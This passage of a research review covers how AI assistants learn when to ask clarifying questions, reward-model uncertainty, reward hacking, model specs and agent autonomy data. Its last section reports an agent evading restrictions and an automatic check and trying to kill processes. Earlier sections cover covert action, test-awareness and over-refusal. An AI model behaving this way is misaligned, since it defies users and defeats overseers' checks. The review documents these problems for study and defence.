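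Asking probably earned some reward directly. The judge's score in the formula covers engagement and interactivity, and under the prompt that the researchers used to measure interactivity in their tests, an assistant that "asks all relevant questions" gets the top score. The judge's score can't explain all of the improvement, because a version of the reward that included it without looking ahead did worse. But no ablation removed the judge's score while keeping the simulated future, so the results don't show whether a shorter path to the right result was enough to make the model ask.

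Wu and colleagues also ran the only large test with real users in these studies. They had 201 people write a blog post, story or personal statement with one of the three assistants, without telling them which. Users of the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than users of the original. They also spent 10.4% less time than users of the original and 15.6% less than users of the model that had been told to ask. One person complained that the instructed model asked "the same questions over and over", and the trained model drew a similar complaint, that it asked for information the user had already given. Training on simulated users therefore carried over to people reasonably well, at least for low-stakes writing tasks.

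### Reinforcement learning with a bonus for asking

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* adds an explicit bonus. Its method, CIGAsk, trains Qwen2.5 models to answer questions, mainly about financial tables. A user might ask for the operating loss without saying which year, when the table lists two. The reward has three parts. The model earns up to 1 point for the words in its final answer that match the correct one. Each clarifying question also earns 0.3 times the increase it produces in the log probability of the right answer, as a frozen copy of the model estimates it. The bonus depends on whether annotators considered the user's request ambiguous:

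| The request is | The model asks | The model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

If a model thinks a request is ambiguous with probability p, asking changes its expected bonus by

0.6 × p − 0.3 × (1 − p)

which is positive whenever p is above one third. Doubling the bonus would leave that threshold unchanged, and so would any change in how much harm a wrong answer does. The other parts of the reward also affect the decision, but this part teaches a rule about ambiguity and leaves out the stakes. By rewarding a correct decision to ask more than a correct decision not to, it also favours asking when in doubt.

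The researchers first fine-tuned the models on example dialogues that contained clarifying questions, but these models never asked any in the tests. After reinforcement learning, the 7B model asked questions about 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones, and its answer score rose from 0.58 to 0.80. It could ask up to three questions per request during training.

Removing the bonus tied to the annotators' labels sharply reduced how often the model asked about ambiguous requests, even though it could still earn reward for correct answers and for informative questions. The paper explains that a model earns the reward for informative questions only when it asks one, so this reward can't teach a model that never asks. The bonus directly penalises the model for failing to ask. Because of this bonus, CIGAsk's results are mostly evidence about explicit transfer.

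An assistant can learn to ask without such a bonus. The steerable self-play method rewards accuracy and subtracts a stated amount for each question. According to the figures in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, the trained assistant asked questions in response to about 43% of ambiguous requests and 21% of clear ones. The experiment used a different base model and a different mix of test requests, so these rates don't show which reward works better. They do show that a language model asked questions because they improved its results, despite the penalty for each one.

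Other recent work assigns credit differently. *Clarify or Answer* (2026), which deals with questions about images, trains one component on labels that specify whether to ask or answer. A second component learns to write the question, and earns half a point if its text ends with a question mark and is under 50 words. It earns more for using words like "which" and "country" that suit the type of missing information. None of this depends on whether the reply helps anyone. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* describes InfoPO, which rewards a question according to how much the user's reply changes what the agent is about to do. This is closer to the value of information, since a question earns nothing if the reply changes nothing, but the reward still doesn't reflect how much the change matters.

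*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) observes that earlier work on agents that use tools mostly evaluated them or had them select from fixed questions. It trains an agent to work out the user's goal during the task, taking account of the state of its tools and whether its previous actions succeeded. This fits the messy folder example better than trivia does, because an agent that can list the files may find that the folder contains no contracts and that it doesn't need to ask. The method rewards questions for the information they provide, so the agent could in principle learn to ask about things that don't affect the task, like the robot that asks about house paint.

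### New tasks and needless questions

A model that has learned to ask may have become better at recognising doubt, or it may simply ask more about everything. A measure called d′, from the psychology of perception, separates the two. It converts the rates of asking about ambiguous and clear requests into positions on a bell curve and subtracts one from the other:

d′ = z(rate when ambiguous) − z(rate when clear)

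A model that asks equally often about both scores 0. A model's score stays the same if it starts asking more often without getting better at telling the two apart. The values below are calculated from the rates in the papers. Some tests are easier than others, so only scores from the same test can be compared.

| Test and model | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA: GPT-3, mostly direct answers in training | 55% | 1% | 2.4 |
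| AmbigQA: GPT-3, balanced training | 93% | 12% | 2.6 |
| Abg-CoQA: original Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 10% | 0.3 |
| Abg-CoQA: CollabLLM | 53% | 28% | 0.7 |
| Abg-CoQA: GPT-4o | 15% | 4% | 0.7 |
| Financial tables: Qwen2.5 7B with ReAct | 33% | 41% | −0.2 |
| Financial tables: CIGAsk 3B | 54% | 18% | 1.0 |
| Financial tables: CIGAsk 7B | 87% | 26% | 1.8 |

Balancing GPT-3's training data changed how often it asked for clarification but had little effect on its ability to tell vague questions from clear ones. Reinforcement learning improved that ability in the Qwen models. With prompting alone, they had asked more about clear requests than ambiguous ones.

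The CollabLLM rows are the best evidence of generalisation. Wu and colleagues trained the model to help with programming, then tested it without further training on questions about written passages. It became better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, matching GPT-4o, a much larger model. However, it also asked for clarification on nearly three times as many clear questions as the original Llama did.

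Most of the other tests stayed closer to the training data. Reflection-DPO did almost as well with new users as with familiar ones, but on the same eight breakfast tasks. Andukuri and colleagues changed only the model that played the user, and the win rate fell from 72% to 65% with one replacement and peaked at 62% with another. CIGAsk worked on two further sets of questions, but the researchers trained a new model for each, so the method transferred rather than a trained model. They also report that the trained models kept their accuracy on unrelated single-turn questions without asking too often.

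When most requests are clear, even a model with a moderate rate of needless questions can ask more needless questions than useful ones. In the financial dataset, 16% of requests are ambiguous. Given 1,000 requests in that proportion, the 7B model would ask questions about 140 ambiguous requests and 218 clear ones, so about three in five of its questions would be unnecessary. Reflection-DPO asked four or five more questions per breakfast than the user had relevant preferences. Patel and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any penalty for asking, and suggest adding one. Their model did ask more questions when more preferences applied, while the untrained models asked about the same number regardless.

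That is some evidence that the models are sensitive to how much there is to find out. But these experiments mostly score a wrong answer as a missed success, with no added penalty for harm. A model trained on such scores has had no chance to learn that asking is more useful before deleting a contract than before naming an actor.

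## Experiments on caution from an uncertain reward model

A reward model usually gives every action a single score, even an action unlike anything its raters saw. If it also estimated the uncertainty of each score, an assistant could avoid actions that might be very bad, such as deleting a kind of file that never appeared in training. Researchers have tried this with hand-written reward functions and with reward models fitted to preference labels. In both cases, the designer chooses the rule that determines how the agent responds to uncertainty.

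### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects only dirt and grass, so she rewards the robot for getting there quickly and staying off the grass. The robot later comes across lava. Her function gives lava an arbitrary value, so a robot that simply maximises the function may drive into it.

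Their remedy is to treat what Alice wrote as evidence of what she wants. They assume that she is more likely to write a reward function the better the behaviour it produces in the training environment. Bayes' rule then gives a *posterior*, an updated belief about the true reward:

P(w | written reward) is proportional to P(w) · exp(β · w·φ) / Z(w)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each type of terrain, and φ records how much of each type the robot crosses in training when it follows the reward function Alice wrote. β measures how good Alice is at writing reward functions, and Z(w) adjusts for the others she might have written. Since the training environment has no lava, the lava entry in φ is zero whatever Alice writes, and the lava weight drops out of the formula. The robot learns about grass from her reward function but stays as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

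Computing Z(w) exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every function Alice could have written, so the researchers tried two approximations. One uses a sample of those functions, and the other applies inverse reinforcement learning to the robot's training behaviour, treating it as a set of demonstrations.

The experiments used grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of the cells in the test maps were lava. A robot that combined the posterior with a cautious planning rule entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. It also did better when two sensors that had always agreed in training gave conflicting readings of lava, with one classifying it as the target. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each cell. It still avoided lava when Alice's reward was a simple function of those numbers. All the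 methods did worse when her reward depended on a classifier that labeled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

### How much of the caution comes from the planning rule

The experiment didn't test a robot that had the posterior but not the cautious rule, so its results don't show how much each contributed. A small example can separate their effects. Suppose a developer gives an assistant a reward of 1 point for each old file it deletes, and tests it on folders where every old file is a draft. A reward of 1 point for each draft deleted and −1 for each contract deleted would have led to the same behaviour in those folders. The assistant assigns a probability of 60% to the written reward and 40% to the alternative. It then finds an old contract. Leaving the contract alone is worth 0 points under either reward.

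| Assistant | Value of deleting the contract | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the written reward literally | 1 | Deletes it |
| Uses the posterior and maximises average reward | 0.2 | Deletes it |
| Uses the posterior and maximises worst-case reward | −1 | Leaves it alone |

The posterior shows that the contract is a doubtful case, and the worst-case rule makes the assistant leave it alone because of that doubt. Without the posterior, the assistant would apply the rule only to the written reward and would delete the contract. If it applied the rule to every reward it could imagine, it would leave the drafts alone too.

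Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain in their appendix that they added worst-case planning because maximising average reward ignores uncertainty about the reward, as the earlier proof about averages implies. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) computes a similar posterior from rewards that a designer wrote for separate environments, but its robot maximises the average reward and so ignores that uncertainty when it plans.

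The worst-case rule also needs a reference point. If the developer measures everything relative to deleting the contract, deletion is worth 0 under both rewards. Keeping the contract is worth −1 under the written reward and 1 under the alternative. Its worst case is −1, which is below 0, so the same rule with the same posterior now deletes the contract. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' tests, the best reference point was the mix of terrain the robot had met in training, which favours routes like the familiar ones.

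The paper acknowledges that worst-case planning would make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. Asking would often be better. In the folder example, an assistant that asked and got a truthful answer would delete the contract only when the developer wanted that, which is worth 0.6 points on average, while the worst-case assistant gets 0. The researchers expected that using the posterior to choose follow-up questions for the designer would be key.

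Bayesian methods of this kind were long limited to small problems. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) computes an approximate posterior from demonstrations in settings as large as two Atari games, using raw pixels. The posterior can also help select the situation in which another demonstration would be most useful. But planning remains a separate step, in which the developer can choose to maximise either the average return or a risk-averse measure.

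### Turning disagreement into a penalty

For reward models fitted to preference labels, the usual substitute for a posterior is an *ensemble*, several reward models trained on the same labels from different random starting points. These models should agree where the labels determine the score and may differ elsewhere. Researchers mostly use this disagreement to reduce *over-optimisation*, also called reward hacking. As a language model is trained towards higher scores, it starts to produce responses that the reward model overrates, and real quality can fall while the score keeps rising.

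*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the scores. Suppose five reward models score one reply 4, 4, 4, 4 and −1, and all score another reply 2.

| Rule | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3 | 2 |
| Lowest score | −1 | 2 |
| Average minus half the variance | 1 | 2 |

The average favours the first reply, and the two cautious rules favour the second.

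In their experiments, a large reward model labelled pairs of responses in place of human raters. The researchers trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on these labels, sometimes after flipping a quarter of them to imitate disagreement among real raters. They then used the ensembles for reinforcement learning with PPO and for *best-of-n* sampling, in which a language model writes n responses and the system returns the one with the highest score.

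With up to 12,500 responses to choose from, ensembles improved quality over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Using the ensemble's average score still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy, but using the cautious rules did not. Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small *KL penalty*, which deducts reward as the language model drifts from its original behaviour. The KL penalty alone had to be 20 times larger to stop over-optimisation, and this reduced quality.

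The researchers also tracked disagreement within the ensemble during PPO with noisy labels. It grew about 2.5-fold when the language model optimised the average score, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. Optimising the average evidently pushed the language model towards responses whose scores were uncertain.

Disagreement between reward models is informative only if their scores share a common zero. Predicted preferences depend only on the differences between a model's scores, so two models can agree on every comparison even if one scores every response ten points higher. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, warns that developers often overlook this. Adding a term to the training objective can stop the scores from drifting.

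### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). For each task and model size, they pretrained five networks from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models. These were almost equally accurate on familiar data. But when two models built on different pretrained networks each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on both summarisation and dialogue.

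Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members differed in pretraining. In best-of-n summarisation, summaries chosen by the average score of five such models beat the original language model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for single reward models. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged the summaries, so all three figures may be too high.

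The choice of rule made little difference, and the plain average usually performed best or close to it. Most of the benefit in these experiments therefore seems to come from combining several estimates, and penalising disagreement seems to add little.

Some errors remained in every ensemble because all the reward models favoured them, so there was no disagreement to penalise. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for summary quality, but became shorter and lost many of their numbers when it was for factual accuracy.

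Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty fairly well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Neural networks fitted to the same labels can all become confident about inputs unlike any in their training data, whereas the formula for written rewards, used for the robot facing lava, keeps its original uncertainty about a terrain that never appeared in training.

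Fein and colleagues found a bias against hedged answers in all five of their reward models, which may be another shared error. An ensemble of those models would show little disagreement about it, so even a very cautious rule for combining their scores would do little to correct it.

### Newer estimates of uncertainty

Pretraining several networks takes a lot of compute, and much later work has looked for ensembles that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that attach several small scoring layers to one shared network or train small add-ons to it. The members of these ensembles share pretraining, so they probably also share many of the errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

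Other methods address the weakness far from the training data more directly than an ensemble does, by measuring how unfamiliar a response is. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises responses whose internal representations are far from those in the fine-tuning data. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a small network learns to predict the features of familiar responses, and its prediction error on a new response is used as a penalty in best-of-n sampling. The paper reports that this reduces reward hacking and proves that it improves on ordinary best-of-n in a simplified linear setting.

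Other methods change the reward model itself. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model to give lower scores where it might otherwise overestimate. Language models trained on its scores did better without a KL penalty than with one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) treats the hidden factors behind each score as uncertain. It reports less over-optimisation and better results on unfamiliar data than strong baselines.

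A Bayesian treatment can also make an agent less cautious. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) analyses a standard interpretation of RLHF as probabilistic inference. Averaging over an uncertain reward r in that framework gives an effective reward of

β · log E[exp(r/β)]

where β is now the weight of the KL penalty. This is always at least as high as the average reward. If β is 1 and the five scores of 4, 4, 4, 4 and −1 are equally likely to be right, the first reply's effective reward is about 3.8, compared with its average of 3. Uncertainty has made the riskier reply more attractive.

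*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses uncertainty to make a policy's behaviour more varied. In its demonstration, the trained policy spreads its actions across the possible rewards in proportion to their weights. Given the original folder request, such a policy would delete only the drafts about 60% of the time and everything from last year about 40%. Varying its actions this way might be useful for generating different solutions to a maths problem, but it is a poor way to handle someone's contracts.

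### Caution in training and caution in use

Penalties for disagreement between the reward models in an ensemble mostly protect the training process. During reinforcement learning, the ensemble scores the language model's responses, and the penalty discourages the model from exploiting doubtful scores. The developer then typically deploys the language model alone, so it doesn't have the ensemble's estimate of uncertainty when a user asks it to clear out a folder. Best-of-n sampling, by contrast, still uses the ensemble to choose between responses after deployment.

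Even then, the ensemble's uncertainty is about how raters would score a response, not about what this user wants. With enough labels from raters who knew their own intent, every reward model would score deleting the drafts above asking. Their scores would agree, so the penalty would disappear and the system would delete the drafts.

*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, separates a reward model's lack of knowledge from randomness in the data, which includes disagreement among raters with different intents. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) discounts the reward for both kinds of uncertainty. In principle, this could teach an assistant to ask. Suppose raters' first, second and third choices count as 1, 0 and −1. Deleting the drafts averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.98, while everyone gives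 the question 0. Subtracting a quarter of the standard deviation lowers the deletion's score to about −0.04, below the question's. But the penalty reflects only how much raters disagree, so the assistant would also ask when a wrong guess hardly mattered.

The word "conservative" can mislead here too. The survey advises developers to increase the KL penalty when the reward model is uncertain, which keeps the language model closer to its original behaviour. If the original model usually guessed, this kind of conservatism preserves the guessing. Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated overall response quality, so their results don't show whether the trained models became more likely to ask or hold back.

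### A pessimistic agent with a proof

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove that an idealised agent will act cautiously in use. It has a belief over *world-models*, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will receive. It also has a mentor, such as a human, who can choose an action for it. At each step:

1. The agent takes its most probable world-models until together they cover a fixed share β of its belief, such as 95%.
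2. It finds the plan with the highest expected reward in the worst of those world-models.
3. It estimates how well the mentor would do, using a world-model and a model of the mentor drawn at random from its beliefs. If the mentor would do better by more than a random margin, or if every plan is worth zero in the worst case, the mentor chooses the action.

An agent may be able to cause an event that has never happened, such as the deletion of a signed contract. One possible world-model matches the real world exactly until someone deletes a contract, after which all rewards are zero forever. Until a deletion happens, no evidence can favour the true world-model over this one. If β is high enough, this model stays in the set and makes deletion worth zero in the worst case, so the agent chooses another action or defers to the mentor. As in the lava example, the training history doesn't rule out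 a bad outcome, and a worst-case rule makes the agent avoid it.

The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w

where w is the probability that the agent initially gave to the disastrous world-model. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires the agent to leave out no more than one hundred-millionth of its belief. A long period under the mentor's control could improve this bound by making the agent more confident in the true world-model before it acts alone.

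Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that its probability of deferring falls towards zero. The agent asks less as it learns, but unlike in fully updated deference, the protection against unprecedented events covers its whole lifetime, because it never collects the evidence that would remove its doubt.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The agent's world-models must include the true world and, for each event that matters, a version of that world in which the event is disastrous. Real rewards must also always stay above some positive minimum. The calculations are intractable except for very simple sets of world-models. The theorem also doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad, and it doesn't protect against repeating an event. For example, once the mentor has deleted one contract, the theorem no longer covers contract deletion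 in general.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies related work by Cohen to the KL penalty, which usually keeps an agent close to a model that imitates trusted behaviour. The paper recommends using a pessimistic imitator instead, which may decline to choose an action and ask for help. An agent kept close to this imitator could also decline, so the penalty would make the agent cautious in use. The paper acknowledges that a continuing need for human oversight may be a significant drawback.

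### When to trust an agent's own uncertainty

To stay cautious after deployment, an agent needs an estimate of its uncertainty. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Ganguly and Křetínský, 2026) describes an agent that guards against a range of possible environments, which narrows as it learns. In the paper's worked example, the agent holds back until it is confident and then switches to the more efficient action. The agent is uncertain about how the environment works, but a designer could try a similar rule for uncertainty about a user's goal.

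Such a rule depends on the accuracy of its estimate. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (2026) tested whether networks that predict a range of future scores in Atari games could identify the safer of two actions. In Breakout, one type of network chose correctly 81% of the time in the situations it rated riskiest, compared with 44% for a rule that used only average scores. In the riskiest situations in Seaquest, the same type of network was right only 24–34% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from choosing at random.

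## Written rules and the conduct of deployed agents

An agent that estimates its own uncertainty poorly can still follow an instruction about when to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document on how their models should behave and train their models to follow it. For the messy folder, this means that someone at the company has decided when an assistant should ask about the contracts, and training passes that decision on by explicit transfer.

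### When to ask, assume or pause

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told the assistant to consider which of its actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. This resembles the value-of-information rule. But OpenAI doesn't want asking to be the default. In a post on its approach to the Spec, it explains that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the real world. An assistant clearing out the folder could presumably choose a name for the archive, but should not guess about the contracts.

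OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, compares the new text with the old. If a request is ambiguous, the assistant should cover the possible meanings where it can. It should check with the user if they might not endorse their own request on reflection, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed.

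In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks the assistant to order chicken pad Thai from somewhere nearby for under $20. An old order confirmation from another restaurant mentions her severe peanut allergy. The good assistant finds a restaurant, then asks before ordering whether to add a note about the allergy. OpenAI counts both ordering without mentioning the allergy and adding the note without asking as mistakes. An assistant whose only objective was her health would add the note, since a needless note does little harm and a missing one could kill her. OpenAI objects that adding it without asking passes on private information she disclosed in a different context. An assistance game would produce the same behaviour only if the reward function also included her privacy.

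The Spec also limits how far the assistant may act on its own estimate of what the user wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the assistant can point out that she may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". This departs from the theory, in which the best robot overrules an order when its estimate of the human's preferences is good enough. A new section of the Spec requires the model to support oversight, correction and shutdown. If the model obeys this rule, it will keep deferring even as it becomes more certain of what people want, whereas an assistant in an assistance game defers less as its doubt decreases.

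OpenAI ranks its instructions by level. Nobody can override "root" instructions, but a user can explicitly override "user" ones. The revision moved the principle of controlling and communicating side effects from root to user level, which thezvi regrets. The revision also added a root-level rule that the model should treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test.

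Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies less on rules. Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good values and judgement, and hopes that Claude, its model, will understand its situation well enough to work out any rule it needs. Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. On long tasks, where waiting for a person can be slow, it should look for ways to ask someone a question while it keeps working, or make choices that are clear and reversible. It should be especially careful with destructive actions, because stopping for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action.

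That last passage describes nearly the same calculation as the one for the folder. It weighs the time a question takes against the harm it might prevent, and favours something like the archive when nobody is available to answer. But a model can learn to agree with the passage without learning to make the comparison, so the training method matters.

### How a document enters training

Anthropic's original method, constitutional AI, has the model criticise and revise its own responses using the written principles. Training therefore doesn't rely solely on human feedback (Fortune, 2026).

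OpenAI has described a method that adds rules to an ordinary reward model. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues broke a policy on refusals into short statements that are true or false of a response, such as that it is judgemental towards the user. A language model estimates how likely each statement is to be true. The total reward is

r(response) + Σ w_i · φ_i(response)

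where r is the reward model's score, φ_i is the estimate for statement i, and w_i is that statement's weight. The researchers fitted the weights so that ideal responses would score above less good ones.

The same method could correct the labels from the folder example, where deleting the drafts scored 0.27 and asking scored 0. Suppose a developer adds the statement "asks before deleting files when the request leaves open which ones", with a weight of 0.5. Asking now scores 0.5, so the assistant learns to ask. However, it would also learn to ask if asking lost the user 8 points instead of 1, even though guessing would then be better. To account for the stakes, the developer would need more statements about permanent deletion, busy users and whatever else might matter.

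With rule-based rewards, only the grader needs to see the rules. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024), also from OpenAI, teaches them to the assistant as well. First, a reasoning model receives a request and the relevant policy, and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, picks out the good examples. The researchers then fine-tune the assistant on these examples with the policy removed, so it has to recall the rules itself. Finally, they train it with reinforcement learning, in which a judge that can see the policy scores the answers.

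A model that recalls a rule and reasons about it could apply it to a case nobody had listed, for example by inferring that cancelling a domain name is as hard to undo as deleting a contract. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of generalisation in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They taught OpenAI's o3 model principles against covert action, meaning deliberately hiding or distorting task-relevant information from people. On tests unlike its training, its rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also reasoned more often about being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert action. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

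Anthropic now combines several methods, according to its Alignment Science Blog. It fine-tunes Claude on documents consistent with the constitution, then on high-quality answers to difficult questions, and uses reinforcement learning in a diverse set of environments. In experiments that mostly started from Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5, all three steps reduced misbehaviour in "honeypot" tests, which give a model an opportunity to act badly. The tests differed from the training, so this is some evidence that the model learns more from the text than a list of cases. But the tests measure serious misbehaviour, and a model could become less likely to betray its users without getting better at asking them what they meant.

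Compliance with a written document is still far from complete. OpenAI measured how often its models followed the Model Spec, before the October 2026 revision:

| Model | Compliance with the Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

These figures cover all of the Spec, including tone and personality, so a model could score well overall and still delete files it should have asked about. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI also said that its current models don't fully reflect the revised version and that it was exploring new ways to train them on its principles.

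### Needless refusals

Training a model to be cautious can make it too cautious. The best-documented form is *over-refusal*, in which a model declines a harmless request, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", because it resembles a harmful one.

Ordinary preference labels can cause over-refusal. Mu and colleagues explain that if annotators don't have precise instructions about safety, their labels may make a model overly cautious or judgemental. The paper therefore combines two measurements into one score. If S is the share of responses that avoid being unsafe and H is the share of harmless requests the model doesn't refuse, the score is

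F1 = 2 · S · H / (S + H)

A model that is never unsafe but refuses a quarter of harmless requests scores about 86%, and one that refuses everything scores 0. A model trained with rule-based rewards scored 97.1%, compared with 91.7% for one trained on human feedback about safety. Guan and colleagues also report that deliberative alignment made models harder to trick into unsafe answers and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

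Better rules improved both caution and helpfulness, at least for refusals, which suggests that more caution doesn't always mean less help. The comparison also shows that precise instructions matter, and a developer could give those to human annotators too. An annotator told to consider every meaning of "old material" might prefer the question about the folder, just as one told what counts as a harmful request would approve fewer needless refusals.

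For an agent, the equivalent of over-refusal is stopping when it should have continued. It may ask a question whose answer it could have looked up, or abandon a job because the next step is hard. Developers train against this too, and that training may cause some of the problems with recent agents.

### Asking and interrupting in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, which can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used it in late 2025 and early 2026. A *turn* in the study begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

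Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. They were also more likely to let it run without approving individual actions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had risen to more than 40%. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand, whereas experienced users watch and step in when something goes wrong.

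Claude asked for clarification more often as tasks got harder, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. Claude itself classified the most common reasons for its questions and for users' interruptions, using samples of 500,000 turns and 500,000 interruptions.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
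|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose an approach | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it something it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude had stalled, was too slow or was overdoing it | 17% |
| To find out what an unclear request meant | 13% | They could manage alone from there | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They preferred to do the next step, such as testing, by hand | 7% |
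| To get permission for an action | 11% | They now wanted something different | 5% |

About 59% of the stops were therefore to find out what the user wanted or would allow. This is much more asking than laboratory measurements of chatbots would suggest, although a programming agent with a user watching differs from a chatbot answering a single question.

Anthropic sees the rise in questions with task complexity as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may be asking unnecessary questions or stopping at the wrong moments. The rise could also come from a fixed rate of asking. An agent that asks at a random 2% of its steps will ask at least one question in 2% of one-step tasks and about 18% of ten-step tasks, regardless of how uncertain it is. A better test would compare tasks of the same length that differ in how ambiguous they are or how much harm a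 mistake would do.

The interruptions give a rough idea of how often a question might have helped. If 32% of interruptions by both beginners and experts supply missing context or a correction, users do this in 1.6% to 2.9% of turns. That range could be too high, because some of those interruptions were about facts that Claude had no reason to doubt, or too low, because users can't correct a mistake they haven't noticed.

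Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. That is around 8,000 apparently irreversible actions, and we can learn very little about them from the average rate of asking. Some of the actions may have been simulations, which Anthropic can't always distinguish from real ones. People seemed less involved in harder tasks, with a human role in 67% of actions on highly complex tasks and 87% on the simplest. Anthropic treats these percentages as upper bounds because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

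Some of the caution in these figures comes from the software around the model. By default, Claude Code needs the user's permission for each action, and a planning feature may affect when it asks questions. A model that never asked on its own would still stop at a permission prompt. When an experienced user turns the prompts off, caution depends more on the model's own judgement.

### When an agent carries on

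OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described problems with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had given some of its staff monitored access to it. Earlier models that ran into a restriction would stop and return to the user, but this one often kept trying, including by looking for ways around the restriction.

In one case, a user had told the model to post its results only on an internal channel, but the public benchmark it was working on included instructions to post them publicly. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions meant to prevent this. Two sources had given it conflicting directions, the mistake would be hard to undo, and it could have asked. Earlier models had also tried to post publicly, but gave up when they couldn't. They stopped partly because they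 lacked persistence, so their restraint was poor evidence that they understood what they were allowed to do.

In another case, an automatic check blocked an action, and the model carried it out another way. It wrote, both to the user and in its private reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the check, so it evidently had the information it needed to stop.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that the models were worse at remembering instructions on long tasks, and that training them to remember made them behave better. Some overstepping may therefore happen because an agent forgets a limit it would have respected an hour earlier. Being less certain about the user's goal wouldn't necessarily help in those cases.

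OpenAI also built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something the user would have refused. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop, and failed only because the command timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the following weeks.

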